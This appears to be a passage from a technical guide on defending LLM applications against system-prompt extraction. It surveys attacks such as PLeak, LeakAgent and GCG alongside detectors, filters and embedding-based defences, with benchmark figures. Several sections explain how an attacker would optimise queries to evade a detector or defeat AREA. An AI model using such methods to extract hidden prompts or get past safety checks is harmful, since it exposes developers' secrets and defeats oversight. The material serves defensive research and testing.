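An attacker who optimises queries can respond to a defence by adding it to their own imitation of the application and running the search again, whereas one who writes queries by hand has to think of a new wording. A defence that stops older queries may not stop this kind of adaptive attack. StruQ, for example, stopped nearly all hand-written injections but failed against GCG more than half the time.

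### Why an old query is a weak test

Suppose Basil's developer adds a detector that gives each query q a risk score D(q) from 0 to 1 and blocks any query above 0.5. PLeak's usual search takes no account of the detector, because it minimises only the loss L(q). An attacker with a copy of the detector can minimise a sum instead:

L(q) + c × D(q)

The attacker chooses c, which sets how much weight the search gives to evading the detector. In an invented example, query X has a loss of 0.2 and a risk score of 0.9, while query Y has a loss of 0.4 and a risk score of 0.1. A search that minimises only the loss returns X, which the detector blocks. With c = 1, the search minimises the sum of the loss and the risk score, which is 1.1 for X and 0.5 for Y. It therefore returns Y, which passes the detector and probably still leaks the prompt. A researcher who tested only X would wrongly conclude that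 the detector works.

Gradients make this search practical because they estimate how every token swap would affect both terms at once. An attacker rarely has the weights of a company's own detector, but some detectors are public, and the attacker can train a substitute for others, just as PLeak uses a shadow model in place of the target model.

### Secrecy rules and quotation marks

The easiest defence is to change the system prompt itself. Hui and colleagues tested two such changes, one of which was an added instruction to ignore requests for the prompt. With that instruction in place, PLeak still recovered 90.6% of their prompts about social situations, while the better set of hand-written queries recovered 24.4%. A prompt counted as recovered if all of it appeared somewhere in the reconstruction. The researchers explain that PLeak treats the instruction as more text to copy.

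Putting the system prompt in quotation marks worked better, reducing the success rate to 48.5% for PLeak and 2.9% for the hand-written set. But the researchers had optimised PLeak's queries on prompts without quotation marks. An attacker who suspected this defence could add quotation marks to the shadow prompts and repeat the search, so an adaptive attack would probably exceed 48.5%.

Both changes are free and need no access to the model. They are worth making against casual attackers, but neither does much to stop someone with a graphics processor and a few hours.

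### Screening the query

A developer can also check each message before the model receives it. The crudest check blocks certain words. In a small adaptive test, Hui and colleagues considered a filter for the word "Instructions" and looked for queries that did not contain it. These queries recovered 65.7% of the social-situation prompts exactly, about the same as the original queries, so the filter failed the test.

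A perplexity filter instead blocks text that a language model finds improbable. For a query of m tokens, the perplexity is

perplexity(q) = exp(−(1/m) × [log Pr(q₁) + log Pr(q₂ | q₁) + … + log Pr(qₘ | q₁, …, qₘ₋₁)])

A message's perplexity is 50 if each token has a probability of 1 in 50, and 50,000 if each has a probability of 1 in 50,000. At 50,000, it is safe to assume that no customer wrote the message. A perplexity filter should therefore catch many strings that were optimised from random tokens. It should do little against the queries that PLeak used on Poe, which were almost entirely readable English. An attacker can also make other queries more readable by adding perplexity to the loss.

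Paraphrasing uses a second model to rewrite each message before passing it on. This would break a query that depends on its exact tokens, but a query that works by asking for the earlier text would probably still work. Paraphrasing could also change a customer's real request. Hui and colleagues suggest perplexity filters and paraphrasing as possible defences but do not test either against PLeak.

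Trained classifiers have had more testing. PromptGuard, a small model from Meta, and LLM Guard, an open-source toolkit, both judge a message by its text. Nayan and colleagues mixed attack queries into five streams of harmless ones and compared these two tools with AdvGuard, their own defence. The table shows the average share of attack queries that each one caught:

| Source of the queries | PromptGuard 2 | LLM Guard | AdvGuard |
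|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written queries and paraphrases | 96% | 93% | 97% |
| PLeak | 57% | 78% | 97% |
| LeakAgent | 35% | 72% | 97% |

PromptGuard catches nearly all the human-written queries but misses two-thirds of LeakAgent's, even though neither LeakAgent nor PLeak optimised its queries to evade PromptGuard. The classifier probably misses them because they don't resemble the attacks in its training data. An attack optimised to evade the classifier could presumably do better.

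### Looking for a pattern across queries

AdvGuard, which Nayan and colleagues published in October 2026, also looks at how a user's messages relate to one another. An attacker who keeps rewording the same request leaves a trail of similar queries, even if each one looks harmless. The system works in stages:

1. A classifier scores each message and blocks it if the risk is at least 0.8.
2. The software converts each remaining message into a vector and links it to the most similar earlier message, provided the similarity is above a threshold.
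3. Linked messages form clusters. Once a cluster has 30 messages, the software adds up its similarity scores and runs a statistical test for unusually high totals.
4. A small neural network examines how the links in a suspicious cluster are arranged. If it judges the cluster to be an attack, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

The last stage exists because a customer who rewrites one recipe many times also produces a large cluster of similar messages. The researchers tested the system inside the PLeak and LeakAgent attack loops on four models. PLeak recovered the full prompt in 1% to 2% of cases, compared with 74% to 97% without a defence. In a separate test with Llama 2 and PLeak's own collections of prompts, the rate was 0% to 2%. LeakAgent recovered up to 9%.

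These figures probably overstate AdvGuard's effectiveness, because the researchers submitted every candidate query that the attacks generated to the defended application. A real PLeak attacker tests the candidates on their own shadow model and sends only the best few. Hui and colleagues needed four queries per application on Poe, far fewer than the 30 that AdvGuard's clusters require, so AdvGuard would have to rely on its first-stage classifier alone.

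That classifier caught at least 95% of the queries in five tests on collections of attacks, but when working alone it caught only 69% of attacks mixed into ordinary conversations. The researchers argue that an attacker would need many more queries to evade AdvGuard, but this assumes that the attacker learns by querying the target, which PLeak doesn't do.

The attacks in these tests were adaptive in that they could react to AdvGuard's refusals, but none used the detector's gradients to lower its risk score. The study excludes attackers who have access to the target model's internals or who spread their queries over several accounts.

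AdvGuard adds about 33 milliseconds per message and wrongly flags up to 3.4% of harmless messages. If one in a thousand messages to a recipe assistant is an attack, flagging 3.4% of the harmless ones produces about 34 false alarms for every real attack.

### Using the model as its own detector

*The Model's Tell* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, August 2026) introduced a detector called LeakGauge. It adds the sentence "Based on the above, I will give my system prompt." after the user's message and reads the probability that the model assigns to each token of that sentence. The sentence is an odd continuation of an ordinary question, but after a request for hidden instructions the probabilities change, even if the model would go on to refuse.

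A neural network with fewer than 500 parameters turns these probabilities into a risk score. The language model doesn't have to generate any text for this check, and if the message is harmless, the software can reuse the processing already done on the input to produce the normal reply. The check adds about 10 milliseconds of delay on Llama 3.1 8B.

The researchers tested LeakGauge on 11 open models, the largest with 2.8 trillion parameters. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless query, where 50% is no better than guessing. This chance was between 94% and 99% when neither the system prompts nor the attack templates had appeared in training. It fell by 18 percentage points on average when they replaced the added sentence with one about planning a weekend trip, so the meaning of the sentence matters.

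In a harder comparison, the detectors were trained on one collection of attacks and tested on another. With the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, LeakGauge caught 96.3% of attacks. PromptGuard 2 caught 33.3% as released and 85.4% after further training on leaking queries.

The main tests of LeakGauge used template attacks, such as a request to turn all earlier messages into a Python list. Zhang, Dong and colleagues also ran a white-box GCG attack that optimises text against LeakGauge's output, which is the right kind of test for a detector with usable gradients. A fair version has to check that the optimised text still extracts the prompt, because a query that evades the detector but no longer works is useless to an attacker.

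LeakGauge needs the model's probabilities for tokens in its input. Standard software for running open models can provide them, but a developer who rents a model may not have access to them. Basil's developer could therefore use PromptGuard or AdvGuard more easily than LeakGauge.

### Checking the reply

An output filter can compare the reply with the real system prompt. Hui and colleagues tested a filter that deletes any sentence of the reply that also appears in the prompt, using the replies from their 50 Poe applications. With the filter, PLeak recovered 34% of the prompts in full, compared with 72% without it. The recovery rate for the better set of hand-written queries fell from 24% to 10%.

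PLeak evaded the filter by asking applications to add a prefix before each sentence. The researchers had designed the prefix for this purpose, so the test is adaptive even though they didn't run a new search against the filter. PLeak had used the same prefix in the unfiltered test, so the fall from 72% to 34% suggests that many applications printed the original sentences without the prefix.

A stricter filter could block any reply that resembles the prompt in meaning. But it would still have to let Basil tell customers that its recipes use at most eight ingredients, which is useful information and also a rule from the prompt. Hui and colleagues point out that an attacker could send many queries that each reveal too little to trigger such a filter, then combine the replies.

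PromptKeeper calculates the average log-probability of the tokens in a reply, rather than comparing sentences, and checks it against the range for harmless replies. A copied prompt is presumably unusual by this measure, because the model can predict each token from the original in its input. If the difference is statistically significant, PromptKeeper discards the reply and generates another with a dummy system prompt, so the model has no real prompt to copy.

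This defence works best when an application's normal replies are all about equally predictable. Basil's replies might include both a standard conversion from cups to grams and a much less predictable invented recipe for cabbage ice cream. The more normal replies vary in predictability, the harder it is to catch leaks without also discarding good replies.

### Training the model or replacing the text

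LeakAgent-D, Nie and colleagues' refusal training, resisted leaks about as well as SecAlign. But a model trained on one attacker's queries may mainly learn to recognise that attacker's style. A harder test is to train a new attack agent against the fine-tuned model and to repeat PLeak's search using that model's gradients.

Fine-tuning is also awkward for a company that runs many products on one model. Yang and colleagues rule it out because a change that protects one application's prompt could make other products worse.

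Two other methods remove the readable prompt from the model's input. PromptObfuscation replaces the prompt's embeddings with vectors that don't correspond to readable text. It uses gradients to find vectors that make the model answer example questions as it would with the original prompt. SysVec instead adds learned vectors to the model's activations in its intermediate layers, so the model has no prompt text to repeat when a query tells it to repeat the text above.

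The vectors capture only behaviour shown in the examples. If none of the example questions gives Basil a reason to mention another shop, the vectors may not include the rule against recommending one. Basil might then recommend another shop to a customer who asks where to buy cheaper cabbage, despite the developer's rule.

An attacker can still optimise queries against this kind of defence. They would turn each shadow prompt p into vectors s(p), then search for a query that makes the model write the original text:

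L(q) = −Σ (1/n) × log Pr(p | s(p) ⊕ q)

This is PLeak's loss with the vectors in place of the readable prompt. The search may fail because the vectors may not preserve the prompt's wording, but testing a query optimised to copy visible text can't establish whether they do.

### What protection costs in usability

To compare defences on equal terms, Yang and colleagues built LeakBench, which they published in June 2026. It has 50 system prompts from real-world sources, 200 attack queries for each of three models, and about 100 harmless queries for each prompt. They tested seven defences, four of which only add text to the prompt:

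- Random insertion puts rare or irrelevant tokens around the prompt.
- Repeated prefix puts a long, meaningless repetition before it.
- Fake prompt adds a decoy for the attacker to find.
- Local lookup tells the model not to quote more than about 20 words.

The other three are PromptKeeper, PromptObfuscation and SysVec. GPT-4.1 scored the attack replies for how much of the prompt they revealed and the replies to harmless queries for quality, both from 1 to 10. The table shows the results for two of the models. It also includes a plain secrecy instruction and the researchers' own method, AREA, which they tested separately on the same benchmark.

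| Defence | Leakage, Llama 2 7B | Leakage, Llama 3.1 8B | Quality, Llama 2 7B | Quality, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy instruction | 4.73 | 6.14 | 7.29 | 7.64 |
| Random insertion | 5.37 | 6.02 | 7.24 | 7.13 |
| Repeated prefix | 5.66 | 5.63 | 7.40 | 7.42 |
| Fake prompt | 5.51 | 6.20 | 7.11 | 7.21 |
| Local lookup | 6.08 | 7.09 | 7.63 | 7.59 |
| PromptKeeper | 2.58 | 5.85 | 3.99 | 5.57 |
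| PromptObfuscation | 1.14 | 1.12 | 4.34 | 5.34 |
| SysVec | 1.08 | 1.11 | 3.98 | 4.36 |
| AREA | 1.57 | 1.40 | 6.53 | 7.13 |

The four wording changes keep replies good but protect the prompt no better than a plain secrecy instruction, and on Llama 2 all four do worse. PromptObfuscation and SysVec almost eliminate leakage, keeping it near the lowest possible score of 1, but they lower the quality of ordinary replies by several points. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop in quality to the limited examples used to train the vectors.

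PromptKeeper has the worst balance between leakage and quality. On Llama 3.1, it leaks about as much as the secrecy instruction but lowers quality by two points. The researchers say it rejects too many harmless replies because those in LeakBench vary more than its method allows for.

Nayan and colleagues got much better results for PromptKeeper when they compared defences on other models. The next table shows how often the full prompt appeared in what each attack recovered from two of them:

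| Defence | PLeak, Llama 3.2 | PLeak, Qwen 2.5 | LeakAgent, Llama 3.2 | LeakAgent, Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 97% | 94% | 98% |
| Instructions before and after the query | 61% | 91% | 81% | 95% |
| Output filter | 14% | 29% | 12% | 33% |
| PromptObfuscation | 2% | 1% | 3% | 14% |
| PromptKeeper | 1% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| AdvGuard | 2% | 2% | 1% | 9% |

Scoring may explain part of the disagreement over PromptKeeper. This table counts only full copies, whereas LeakBench also gives points for partial leaks and paraphrases. The two studies also used different models and attack queries. The table doesn't include the quality of ordinary replies, so it can't show whether PromptKeeper kept leakage low by rejecting a large share of good answers. On these models, AdvGuard stops about the same share of leaks as PromptKeeper and PromptObfuscation, and its main advantage is that it needs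 less access to the application.

LeakBench's leakage scores come from fixed queries. These include PLeak's released queries, but Yang and colleagues didn't optimise them again for each defence. The poor scores of the prompt-based defences are still informative, because even fixed queries defeat them. The near-perfect scores of PromptObfuscation and SysVec are harder to interpret, because queries optimised against those defences might still extract the prompt.

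### AREA

Yang and colleagues designed AREA to keep the full system prompt while giving more force to its secrecy rule. It follows from their finding that replies in successful attacks pay relatively little attention to the rule. The developer adds a rule with a fixed refusal phrase, and the software places eight learned vectors between the rule and the user's message. Training leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts only these vectors, using a sum of three losses:

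L = λₜ × L_attention + λ_b × L_refusal + λᵤ × L_usability

1. L_attention is −log(A_rule ÷ A_query), where the two terms are the average attention per token that the first token of the reply gives to the rule and to the query. Training calculates it on harmless queries, so that the vectors don't depend on the wording of particular attacks.
2. L_refusal is the negative log-probability of the fixed refusal phrase after a leaking query.
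3. L_usability measures how far the model's token probabilities on harmless queries move from those of the undefended application.

The default weights are 1, 0.5 and 1. Training uses 200 general questions and only 20 leaking queries, and takes about nine minutes per system prompt on a high-end graphics processor. Without the usability loss, the model produced incoherent text. Untrained random vectors in the same place gave almost no protection.

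On LeakBench, AREA leaked slightly more than SysVec but gave much better replies to ordinary users. Its usability scores were on average over 33% higher than those of PromptObfuscation and SysVec. To summarise the balance, the researchers combine protection P and usability U, each scaled from 0 to 1, into a single score:

balance = 2PU ÷ (P + U)

AREA scored 0.77 on Llama 3.1, compared with 0.62 for PromptObfuscation, 0.60 for SysVec and 0.49 for the secrecy instruction. The score weights protection and usability equally, so a developer who cares far more about secrecy could reasonably prefer SysVec.

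The researchers also tried AREA on three software agents built on Qwen3-30B. One played a character, one followed a long list of rules, and one looked up information in a document collection. All three worked about as well with AREA as without a defence, while only the character agent did with PromptObfuscation. The agents' software couldn't accept learned vectors, so both methods used ordinary tokens in this test.

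Training AREA is also about three times faster than training the methods that replace the prompt. Yang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain this. If k vectors of d numbers each must distinguish N possible prompts, and each number can take M distinguishable values, then

k × d ≥ log N ÷ log M

The inequality is correct but too loose to explain the difference. A single vector in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 numbers. Even if each number could take only two values, the vector could distinguish 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ prompts, while a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 2¹¹⁵² prompts of 77 tokens. The more likely explanation is that AREA has less to learn, because the prompt is still there.

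### How AREA fares when the attacker adapts

Yang and colleagues tested AREA against attackers who know how it works. They first wrote queries that target its weak points, for example by imitating the secrecy rule, burying the request under long harmless text, or asking for the prompt in code. These queries got average leakage scores of 6.1 to 7.5 out of 10 without a defence, and 1.0 to 1.3 with AREA.

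The researchers also tested AREA against their searches in which a language model rewrites the queries over many rounds. It held up fairly well against attackers who used known prompts or ratings of the replies, but less well when the researchers picked the reply closest to the true prompt. After 90 rounds, the semantic similarity between that reply and the prompt reached about 0.67, close to the average for a plain secrecy instruction on LeakBench. The leaks were mostly paraphrases. Lowering the weight on usability to between 0.4 and 0.6 restored some protection.

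None of these attacks used gradients, although an attacker has everything needed for a gradient search against AREA, because its code and the models in its main tests are public. Someone attacking an application on Llama 3.1 could write a similar secrecy rule for 16 shadow prompts and train AREA's vectors for each, which would take about two and a half hours. They could then run PLeak on the 16 defended prompts to search for a query that makes the model copy its prompt despite the vectors. The query might not transfer to the real application, whose vectors would differ, but this would be a far more demanding test of AREA than PLeak's old queries.

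AREA also requires control over the vectors that enter the model, so it is intended for the platform that hosts applications. If Basil's developer rents a model and can send it only text, they can't install AREA themselves.

### Keeping secrets out of the prompt

Since no defence here reliably stops every leak, developers should assume that someone will eventually read the system prompt. They should therefore keep passwords, keys and access controls outside the prompt, in software that the model can't override. Yang and colleagues note that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, included system prompt leakage in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for language-model applications.

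Yang and colleagues cite two incidents in which the leaked prompt was only part of the problem. In Windsurf, a coding tool, an attacker could use what the leaked prompt revealed to abuse a poorly protected function for reading web addresses and obtain configuration files. In the other, crafted messages made an email assistant reveal its prompt and bypass limits on what it was allowed to do. Hiding the prompts better would have made these attacks harder to plan, but the underlying faults would have remained.

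Yang and colleagues contacted 368 developers whose prompts had leaked, and many were surprised that users could extract the prompts at all. Some then removed personal details or cancelled exposed credentials, including the developer of the travel planner whose prompt contained a mapping key.

Suppose Basil can order groceries for delivery. The developer could put the key to the ordering service in the prompt, with an instruction to use it only for customers who have logged in. Anyone who extracted the prompt could place orders without Basil. The developer could instead have the model send a request to the chain's server, which would check the customer's login and add the key. A customer who extracted that prompt would learn that Basil can place orders, but would still have to log in to place one.
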